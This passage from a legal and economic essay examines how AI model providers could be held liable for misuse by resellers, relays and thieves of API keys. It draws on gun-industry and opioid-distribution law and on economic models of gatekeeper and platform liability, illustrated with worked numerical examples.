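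Federal courts have refused to let plaintiffs use general nuisance statutes this way. But Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed the families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 to bring a claim under the state's general law on unfair trade practices, because they alleged that the rifle's advertising had promoted illegal violence. The families settled with Remington, the main defendant, for $73 million in 2022.

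### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, alleging that they helped arm its drug cartels. The manufacturers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, who sell to the public. Mexico alleged that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to traffickers, and that the manufacturers knew who these dealers were and kept supplying them. It also alleged that the manufacturers refused to restrict bulk sales and designed some guns, such as a Colt pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, to appeal to cartels.

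In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* that the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act barred Mexico's suit. Mexico had relied on the Act's predicate exception, arguing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime means taking part in it as something one wishes to bring about. She had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified the dealers or any particular illegal sale, and it had not explained why manufacturers that sold only to independent distributors would know what individual dealers did "two levels down". By Mexico's account, the manufacturers treated rogue and honest dealers alike.

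Justice Kagan classed gun makers' failure to police dealers as an omission, which rarely counts as aiding a crime "absent an independent duty to act". The companies' indifference was not enough to make them liable, as in the case against Twitter over Islamic State's use of its platform.

The decision also indicates what would have made Mexico's case stronger. Kagan contrasted it with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor distribute morphine illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him special discounts on his biggest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after federal narcotics officials warned it that it was supplying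 lawbreaking doctors.

Mexico would therefore have had a better chance if it had named the dealers, shown that the manufacturers had reports about them, and found special discounts that rewarded the dealers' unusual orders. Kagan doubted that selling to a known rogue dealer on ordinary terms could ever be enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson put more weight on Mexico's failure to tie its claims to particular statutory violations. In her view, Congress wanted legislators, not judges, to decide what the gun industry must do.

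### State laws that use the exception

Some state legislators have since imposed such duties. New York's 2021 law prohibits gun companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through their sales, and requires them to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent unlawful sales and use. These include screening to keep guns from traffickers and straw purchasers, who buy for someone else while claiming to buy for themselves, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* page. The law also covers sellers of computer code for manufacturing guns.

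The law is meant to supply the predicate violation that the federal exception requires. The Second Circuit, in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), refused to strike it down because it expressly regulates guns and at least some suits under it would satisfy the federal Act. The judges did not decide whether a victim could sue under it without proving knowledge and proximate cause, so a company can raise that defence when sued. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but complained that "a mob of public and private actors" could enforce the law, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

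The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal on 15 June 2026, according to Stempel (2026), in *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits*. This left New York's law in force without endorsing it. The gun-control group Everytown, in *Which states have expanded legal accountability for the gun industry?*, counts 11 states with laws that expand the industry's liability. In September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the industry's challenge to New Jersey's law proceed, according to Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, a commentary by a law professor who considers that law invalid. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take up the question.

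### Suspicious orders of opioids

The company in *Direct Sales* was a criminal defendant, so prosecutors had to prove that it intended to help the doctor. Opioid companies now have duties that apply regardless of intent. DEA rules under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 require manufacturers and distributors to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report those orders to the agency. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or very different from the customer's normal pattern. Congress added this duty to the Act itself in 2018.

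Under *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a company that receives an order with one of the suspicious features must report it, and must not ship it, unless an investigation removes the suspicion. Masters, an Ohio wholesaler, had software that held orders out of line with a pharmacy's earlier purchases. Its employees often released, reduced or deleted the held orders without a proper investigation or a report. The DEA revoked the registration Masters needed to sell controlled drugs, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. The DEA did not have to prove that any particular pill reached an addict.

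In AI, the rule would suit cases where a stolen key suddenly drives an account's spending far above normal. The provider would have to hold the requests and contact the account's owner before answering any more. A provider that ignored its own alerts would be in the same position as Masters.

### Mallinckrodt's resale data

A manufacturer can tell from its own orders what wholesalers buy, but not which pharmacies they supply. Mallinckrodt, a leading maker of generic oxycodone, could learn this from wholesalers' claims for refunds, known as chargebacks. For example, if Mallinckrodt sold a wholesaler a case of pills for $100 but had promised a pharmacy a price of $80, the wholesaler would sell the case to the pharmacy for $80 and claim the other $20 from Mallinckrodt. To support the claim, the wholesaler had to tell Mallinckrodt which pharmacy had bought the pills and how many.

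The Justice Department alleged that Mallinckrodt had supplied ever larger quantities of oxycodone without reporting suspicious orders, and that wholesalers had passed the drug on to pharmacies and pain clinics. In July 2017 the company agreed to pay $35 million and acknowledged that parts of its monitoring before 2012 had not met standards the DEA had set out in letters to the industry. It also promised to use chargebacks and other data to look for suspicious sales by its distributors and report them to the DEA. This duty is weak precedent because it came from a settlement, not from a court's interpretation of the regulation. But it does show that a manufacturer can monitor its distributors' sales when it already receives the records.

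The government had even better data, because manufacturers and distributors must report their opioid sales to the DEA. *The Washington Post* used these reports to calculate that the companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. But for years distributors could not see one another's sales. A pharmacy that wanted 120,000 pills a month could order 30,000 from each of four distributors, none of which would know the total. In 2018 Congress required the DEA to let companies see how many distributors supplied a pharmacy and the total amount they sold to it.

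### The settlements and the nuisance cases

States and thousands of local governments sued the opioid industry, and many argued that it had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. In settlements finalized in 2022, the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion. Most of the money goes to governments for treatment and prevention, not to people who became addicted. The distributors must also send their shipment data to an independent clearinghouse, which combines it, and keep their sales staff out of decisions about suspicious orders.

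Appeals courts have disagreed about the nuisance theory. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, reasoning in part that a manufacturer cannot control its product after selling it. In December 2024, Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, which undermined a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains. But in October 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived a suit by the city of Huntington, West Virginia, and its county against the three distributors, because it expected the state's courts to apply nuisance law to opioid distribution.

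The Tennessee plaintiffs have also pleaded public nuisance against xAI. Oklahoma's argument about control would help Stability AI, because people download its models, but not a provider that runs its model itself. Ohio's approach could defeat a claim against xAI or Stability AI if a court treated the model as a product.

### How the two trades compare

The table sets federal gun law, New York's addition to it and the opioid rules against the same four features as the other regimes.

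| | Guns, federal law | Guns, New York | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers liability | An injury, plus one of the Act's exceptions | Endangering the public, or having no reasonable controls | Failing to act on an unusual order, even if nobody gets hurt |
| What the company must know | Under the predicate exception, that it was violating a gun-sales law | That it was creating the danger, or that it was ignoring the risk; the duty to have controls specifies no state of mind | Only what its own order data would reveal |
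| What it must do | Sell to licensed buyers and keep records | Screen out traffickers and straw purchasers | Detect suspicious orders, report them, and stop them unless it can clear them |
| Who can enforce it | ATF, and victims who fit an exception | The state, local governments and victims | The DEA; states and cities sue under other laws |

Differences in the companies' data help explain why the gun and opioid cases ended differently. A gun manufacturer gets inquiries about individual guns and never learns the results. An opioid company gets regular orders from the same customers, and some manufacturers also had records of where wholesalers sent the pills. The opioid plaintiffs could therefore point to specific orders that a company should have stopped, which Mexico could not do in its case against gun makers.

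Politics also explains part of the difference, because Congress intervened to end the suits against gun makers but not those against opioid companies. If Congress had extended the DEA's suspicious-order duty to gun makers, a manufacturer that ignored a dealer's suspicious orders would have had the "independent duty to act" that was missing in Mexico's case. A legislature could likewise require model providers to act on warning signs without changing the law on aiding and abetting.

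### Which trade each route resembles

An approved gateway is most like an opioid distributor. The provider knows who the gateway is, supplies it continuously and can require it by contract to report on its customers. If the provider gave a gateway discounts for particular customers, the claims for those discounts would work much like Mallinckrodt's chargebacks. If sued for aiding and abetting, the provider would still cite Mexico's case, because an independent gateway stands between the provider and the wrongdoer.

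When people reach OpenAI's model through a wrapper, the comparison depends on whether the wrapper, here the letter app, sends safety identifiers. Without them, OpenAI is in much the same position as a gun manufacturer that cannot tell which dealer is corrupt, but with them it has records closer to Mallinckrodt's. ATF withholds its trace results from gun makers, whereas OpenAI could get the identifiers by requiring them.

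Unlike the rogue gun dealers in Mexico's lawsuit, a relay buys directly from the provider, so the provider cannot rely on the reasoning about dealers "two levels down". The provider can argue that it doesn't know which accounts belong to the relay. If it does know, and gives those accounts volume discounts, the case begins to resemble *Direct Sales*. A relay that spreads its traffic over several providers is more like the pharmacy with four wholesalers, and a clearinghouse could show the providers the relay's total use.

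Stolen credentials are at first like stolen guns. One of the original plaintiffs in *Hamilton* was a woman whose husband was killed with a revolver that a burglar had stolen from its lawful owner two weeks earlier. The manufacturer could have done nothing about that gun once it was stolen, but a model provider can disable a stolen key. Gun dealers must report thefts to the authorities within 48 hours, and a similar rule for API customers would help providers learn which keys to disable.

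### Where both comparisons fail

Smith & Wesson can't stop a pistol it has sold from firing, and Mallinckrodt can't recall a pill the pharmacy has sold, but a model provider can refuse each new request. If OpenAI kept serving the forger after its filters had flagged his letters, it would be harder to describe its help as a past sale or a mere failure to intervene. This argument is limited because the Supreme Court called Twitter's continuing service to Islamic State supporters passive, although Twitter did not write their posts and OpenAI's model would write the forger's next letter.

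The opioid comparison fails because order volume is a less reliable sign of misuse for AI. In 2016 the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reported that distributors had shipped nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 392 people. That was about 23,000 pills per resident, far beyond any plausible medical need. Letters have no comparable limit, and an honest letter app may grow tenfold in a month. The forger's letters would be too few to make an order look unusual, and a single letter was enough to cost the teacher her savings. A suspicious-order rule for AI could use volume to find stolen keys and some relays, but finding the forger would require looking at what people ask for.

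## Which regime prevents the most harm at the least cost

Looking for criminals costs money, and a provider that looks harder also turns away more honest customers. Economists therefore compare liability rules by adding up the remaining harm, the cost of prevention, and the value of the honest business lost. The rule with the smallest total often allows more harm than some alternatives.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

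The usual starting point is the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. The idea comes mainly from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Under the test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a court decides whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could have prevented, discounted by the chance of that harm. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that the court should instead decide which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party pays for the harm, and so has reason to take any precaution that is worth its cost.

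The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used this idea to criticise a Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. Cato argued that a brokerage can avoid a violation more cheaply than the model's maker, because it knows what it is doing with the model and has a compliance team. Even an individual can pay for legal advice about one plan, whereas the provider would have to guard against every possible violation. The argument is convincing for brokerages, which have money and a licence to lose. It doesn't help with the forged bank letter, because the man who could prevent the fraud most cheaply is committing it deliberately.

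When a wrongdoer is out of reach, courts have often held someone else liable. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Offline Antecedents for Platform Liability* explains this as a search for the least-cost avoider among those who can control the wrongdoer or limit the damage. In an AI supply chain, the least-cost avoider depends on the precaution. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that a firm may be unable to undo a choice its supplier made. The letter-app company can't retrain OpenAI's model to refuse more requests, so OpenAI is the least-cost avoider for that precaution. The app company is the least-cost avoider for making users log in, and the owner of an API key is the least-cost avoider for keeping it secret.

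### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. A man with $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. He takes too little care, and he may take up risky activities he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. He also has little reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses he would never have to pay.

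Negligence works better than strict liability when the defendant can pay some, but not all, of the damages. Suppose a gateway has $300,000, and its customers have a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Spending $20,000 on a precaution would cut that chance to 7 per cent, preventing $30,000 of harm on average. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the gateway only $9,000 (3 per cent of $300,000), so the gateway wouldn't take it. Under negligence, a careful gateway owes nothing, so the precaution would save it $30,000 (10 per cent of $300,000) and the gateway would take it.

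One remedy Shavell discusses is extending liability to someone who has money and some control over the wrongdoer. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should hold people such as accountants and lawyers liable for misconduct they neither commit nor mainly benefit from but might be able to prevent. A gatekeeper prevents misconduct by refusing to cooperate, which works only if the wrongdoer can't easily go elsewhere. Open-weight models therefore weaken gatekeeping against forgers more than against people who need the strongest models.

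*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) warns that gatekeeper liability is hard to justify because it adds to the penalties for the wrongdoers themselves. Its supporters must therefore show that the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. This objection is strongest where a solvent gateway could pay for its own mistakes, and weak where the direct wrongdoer is a thief who can't be identified.

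Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) models the harm that buyers of products such as guns do to strangers. If buyers can pay for the harm, only they should be liable. If buyers can't pay and are otherwise alike, the manufacturer should cover the shortfall, because the price will then reflect the harm and it will make safer products.

When buyers differ in how much harm they cause, holding the manufacturer liable can eliminate almost all of society's gain from a product. In one of their examples, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 buyers, 99 harm nobody and value the product at $12.99. The other causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If the manufacturer is not liable, it charges $10, everyone buys, and society gains $296.02 after subtracting the harm. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge $13 to cover the average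 harm, a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They leave, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful buyer remains, which reduces society's gain to one cent.

A surcharge on API use could drive away a student with a hobby project but not a forger, who spends only a few dollars. Provider liability is therefore more likely to prevent harm if it makes providers find bad customers than if it only raises prices for everyone.

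*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms for each contact with a user and can also audit firms and block the harmful ones. Suppose, for example, that a safe firm gains $20 from each contact and causes $100 of harm one time in ten. A harmful firm gains $30 and causes the same harm half the time, so each of its contacts costs society $20 on average, after counting its gain. Neither firm can pay damages. The platform charges $20, the most that safe firms will pay, and the harmful firm pays it too. A platform with immunity earns $20 from each of the harmful firm's contacts, so it has no reason to look for that firm.

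If the platform must pay for all the harm, it pays an average of $50 in damages on each of those contacts and collects a $20 fee, so it loses $30. Society loses only $20, so the platform spends too much on audits. If the platform pays only $80 of each $100 in harm, its average loss is also $20. Hua and Spier conclude that a platform should sometimes pay less than the full shortfall.

Their conclusion depends on counting the harmful firm's profit as a benefit to society, which is reasonable for a careless shop but odd for a forger. If the forger's profit isn't counted, society loses $30 per contact, and full liability gives the platform the right incentive. Hay and Spier call the treatment of criminals' gains debatable, and most people would surely exclude gains from deliberate fraud.

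Hua and Spier find a weaker case for liability when the victims are the platform's own customers, who may avoid a platform they think unsafe. The retired teacher is not OpenAI's customer, so she cannot punish it this way. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, give this as one reason economics does not support broad immunity for platforms. They also cite platforms' growing ability to monitor wrongdoers automatically, and the fact that some wrongdoers cannot pay.

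### One thousand resellers

An invented example helps to compare the rules. A provider sells access to 1,000 resellers, 20 of which are bad. Each bad reseller causes $1 million of harm a year and cannot pay for any of it. Each of the 980 good ones is worth $50,000 a year to society. The provider earns $10,000 a year from every reseller. It can check a reseller for $2,000, and the check catches 80 per cent of the bad ones but also rejects 5 per cent of the good ones.

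| Yearly cost if the provider checks | To society | To a provider that must pay for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the 4 bad resellers that pass | $4m | $4m |
| 1,000 checks | $2m | $2m |
| 49 good resellers rejected | $2.45m | $0.49m |
| 16 bad resellers rejected | None | $0.16m |
| **Total with checks** | **$8.45m** | **$6.65m** |
| **Total without checks** | **$20m** | **$20m** |

Checking resellers saves society $11.55 million. A provider with immunity would still not check, because checking would cost it $2.65 million in fees and lost business and save it nothing. Under strict liability, it would check, because it would lose $6.65 million if it did and $20 million if it didn't. Under a negligence rule that treats the check as reasonable care, it would check and pay only the $2.65 million, but victims of the four remaining bad resellers would get nothing.

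A regulator could instead require checks and fine providers that skip them. A provider will comply if its expected fine exceeds $2.65 million. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the actual fine must exceed $26.5 million.

Notice and removal does surprisingly well. If victims complain and the provider removes each bad reseller after three months, harm falls to $5 million. Adding checks would then prevent another $4 million of harm but cost $4.45 million, so it would not be worthwhile. Checks become worthwhile if removal takes more than about 100 days.

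But notices only work if victims can name the reseller and removed resellers stay away. The teacher can't name the reseller, and if removed resellers return at once under new names, as relay operators can, harm stays at $20 million. Checks are also weaker if applicants can keep trying. A bad reseller with a one-in-five chance of passing each time has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so a provider needs to recognise people it has already rejected.

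The result also depends on how common bad resellers are. At least six of the thousand would have to be bad for the checks to prevent enough harm to cover their cost. Nobody has measured the real share.

### When liability makes a provider too cautious

Now suppose each bad reseller causes $5 million of harm, and the provider can buy a stricter check at the same price. The stricter check catches 95 per cent of the bad resellers but rejects 40 per cent of the good ones.

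| Under strict liability | Ordinary check | Stricter check | No sales to resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad resellers remaining | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Good resellers lost | 49 | 392 | 980 |
| Cost to the provider | $22.65m | $11.11m | $10m |
| Cost to society | $24.45m | $26.6m | $49m |

The ordinary check is better for society, but the provider prefers the stricter one because it loses only $10,000 for each good reseller it rejects, while society loses $50,000. The provider would do even better to stop selling to resellers, unless it could raise its prices enough to cover the difference. Banks reason similarly when they close whole groups of accounts.

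Providers that earn more of the value they create have less reason to over-block. If this provider earned the full $50,000 from each reseller, it would choose the ordinary check. In Hua and Spier's model, the platform captures all of the safe firms' gain, and mistaken rejections make it too reluctant to audit. AI providers probably capture much less, since they compete on price and many of the benefits go to their customers' customers.

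A legislature could reduce over-blocking by making the provider pay for only part of the harm. If it paid 20 per cent, the ordinary check would cost it $6.65 million and the stricter one $7.11 million, so it would choose the ordinary check. Any share from about 4 to 23 per cent would have the same effect. However, no legislature would know the figures this precisely, and victims would recover only a fraction of their losses. A negligence rule that required only the ordinary check would also avoid over-blocking, because the provider would gain nothing by using the stricter one.

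Once each bad reseller causes more than about $5.7 million of harm, the stricter check is better for society too, even though it blocks some legitimate resellers. A rejection rate that would be far too high for a model that writes letters could be sensible for one that can help people attack a power grid.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by the Cato Institute, expects that full liability for everything AI produces would probably bankrupt its providers. The example partly supports this, since liability for $5 million per bad reseller makes the whole reseller business unprofitable. But liability also creates demand for safer technology. Spier and Van Loo cite research on medical devices which found that, on average, this effect outweighed the discouragement to inventors. We don't know whether the same is true of AI, but a company selling better fraud filters would find more buyers if providers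 had to pay for losses from fraud.

### Each regime on each route

The example treats all bad resellers alike, but a letter app with one dishonest user needs a different response from a relay.

| Regime | Wrapper | Approved gateway or cloud marketplace | Relay | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, or liability only for intended help (common carriers, gun makers, *Cox*) | No legal reason to act on flagged letters | No legal reason to review gateways | Provider can keep the relay's business | Provider acts only to keep its customer happy |
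| Negligence | Useful once flags point to one user, but rarely covers lost money | A court can judge how well the provider reviewed the gateway | Useful once there are warning signs | Useful, since a jump in spending is a warning |
| Strict product liability | May drive out small apps | Provider can recover from a solvent gateway | Strong reason to hunt for relays | Strong reason to detect theft quickly |
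| Notice and removal | Can stop one user if the app sends identifiers | Gateway can remove one customer | Operator returns under a new name | Disabling the key works until the thief steals another |
| Customer checks (banks, European marketplaces) | Identify the app company but not the forger | Good fit, because the provider can inspect the gateway's own checks | Raise the relay's costs, but borrowed papers can defeat them | Useless when the account opens |
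| Registration, signing and traceback (phone companies) | Can reach the user if the app keeps records | Good fit, and removal applies at every provider | Exclude only the relays that someone detects | Trace may end at the key's owner |
| Suspicious-order duty (opioids) | Misses a few hundred letters in normal traffic | Prompts questions when traffic changes | Finds large relays that don't split their traffic | Good fit, because theft changes use suddenly |

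On the wrapper route, the $2,000 would be better spent on linking each user's requests than on checking an honest app company. On the gateway route, checks cost little per app. If a gateway serves 1,000 apps, a $2,000 review of its procedures costs $2 per app.

A solvent gateway should normally pay first, with the provider covering only what the gateway cannot. This is Hay and Spier's rule for manufacturers. It also avoids a problem described in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo 2023), where sellers spend less on safety when a platform shares their liability. That problem doesn't arise with relay operators, who don't intend to pay.

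For relays, strict liability has the advantage, not shown in the example, that the provider can try several detection methods and keep the best, while a regulator would have to guess which ones work. Hay and Spier make the same point about manufacturers, who usually know more than regulators about how to make a product safer. The danger is that the provider will use this freedom to close every account that looks unusual.

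Responsibility for a stolen API key shifts from its owner to the provider. The owner can prevent the theft at the lowest cost by keeping the key out of public code, but once the thief starts using it, the provider can stop the harm at the lowest cost.

### A safe harbour that providers have to earn

One way to combine these regimes is to make providers strictly liable for harm that comes through resellers, but exempt those that check their resellers, require them to keep user records and pass on identifiers, answer traceback requests within a day, and cut off any reseller that ignores them. In the original example, a provider would spend $2.65 million, plus the cost of answering traces, to avoid $20 million in liability.

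Providers would have little reason to qualify for an exemption unless they were otherwise liable, just as internet companies have had little reason to qualify for the copyright safe harbour since *Cox*. The teacher's claim for lost savings would fail in most American states, so a legislature would have to create that claim before offering an exemption from it.

The best objection to the safe harbour is that providers would do only what it required. Suppose a new check caught 90 per cent of bad resellers instead of 80, at the same price and without wrongly rejecting any more good ones. It would save society $2 million a year. A strictly liable provider would buy it, but a provider inside the safe harbour would gain nothing from it and would lose $20,000 of business from the two extra resellers it rejected.

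A regulator can raise the required standard as methods improve, although regulators are often slow. The law can also withdraw the provider's protection for a particular reseller once the provider receives a credible warning about it. The provider would then have a financial reason to deal with the four bad resellers that passed its check. Economists have not settled how such a rule compares with strict liability in general. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that whether strict liability or negligence is better depends largely on how a platform charges its users.

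### Liability that rises with knowledge and danger

Another design increases the provider's share of the loss as it learns more about the misuse. For ordinary text, the provider would owe nothing for losses caused by a stranger's first few letters, part of the loss once it had clear warnings, and all of it if it kept serving him after a confirmed report. For tools that edit photographs of real people or find security flaws in software, it would owe the whole loss from the start.

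Suppose OpenAI must block a user after 40 flagged letters, and its filter catches 90 per cent of forgeries. The forger would be blocked after about 44 of his 300 letters, which would stop the other 256, or about 85 per cent, unless he registered again. This rule would provide most of the benefit without making OpenAI pay for letters it had no reason to suspect.

*Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* (Gaske, 2023) proposes a related sliding scale, under which providers are liable when known and practicable technology could have prevented the injury. Gaske argues that regulators can achieve at most two of innovation, protection against systemic risk and clear rules, and would give up some clarity. That would burden a small gateway, which can't afford a lawyer to estimate where it stands on the scale.

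The more serious objection is that the scale, like other rules based on knowledge, rewards providers for staying ignorant. Hua and Spier mention a similar complaint about European safe harbours, which critics say discourage platforms from monitoring.

The law can treat a provider as knowing whatever it would have learned from the required monitoring. Banks' duty to report what they have "reason to suspect" works similarly. Under that rule, a provider that switched off its filters would be treated as though they had flagged a forger they would have caught. Courts would need evidence of what the filters would have found, so providers with zero-retention contracts would have to keep at least a count of suspicious requests under each identifier.

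### Insurance and a fund for victims

A legislature could also require resellers to carry insurance for the harm their customers do. If insurers could not tell good resellers from bad, each of the 1,000 resellers would pay about $20,000 a year, and many small ones would close. If insurers ran the provider's check first, they would accept 935 resellers and charge each about $6,400 to cover the checks and the remaining harm.

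*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk when insurers can see how careful their customers are, and to increase it when they can't. An insurer could see a good deal about a gateway, such as whether it keeps user records and answers complaints. The insurer would also have no interest in taking the gateway's customers, unlike a provider that both reviews gateways and competes with them.

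Insurance does little about the worst resellers, however, because relay operators would not buy it and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes. Requiring resellers to have a minimum amount of money instead would exclude many honest start-ups and do nothing about resellers who use false names.

A compensation fund is the best answer to this objection. Some American states have one for people injured by drivers who cannot pay, and in New Jersey motor insurers contribute to it. If AI providers paid for a similar fund, they would need to contribute about $4,300 for each reseller they accepted to cover the $4 million of harm that remains after checks. A flat charge would give providers no reason to check resellers, so each provider's contribution should rise with the harm that investigators trace to its accounts. The fund could still pay victims whose harm nobody could trace.

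For the teacher, the cheapest remedy may lie outside AI law. If her bank had to reimburse her for the fraudulent transfer, as British payment firms often must, she would not have to prove that a model wrote the letter, or which one. The teenagers in Tennessee do not have this option, because the harm done to them did not involve a bank.
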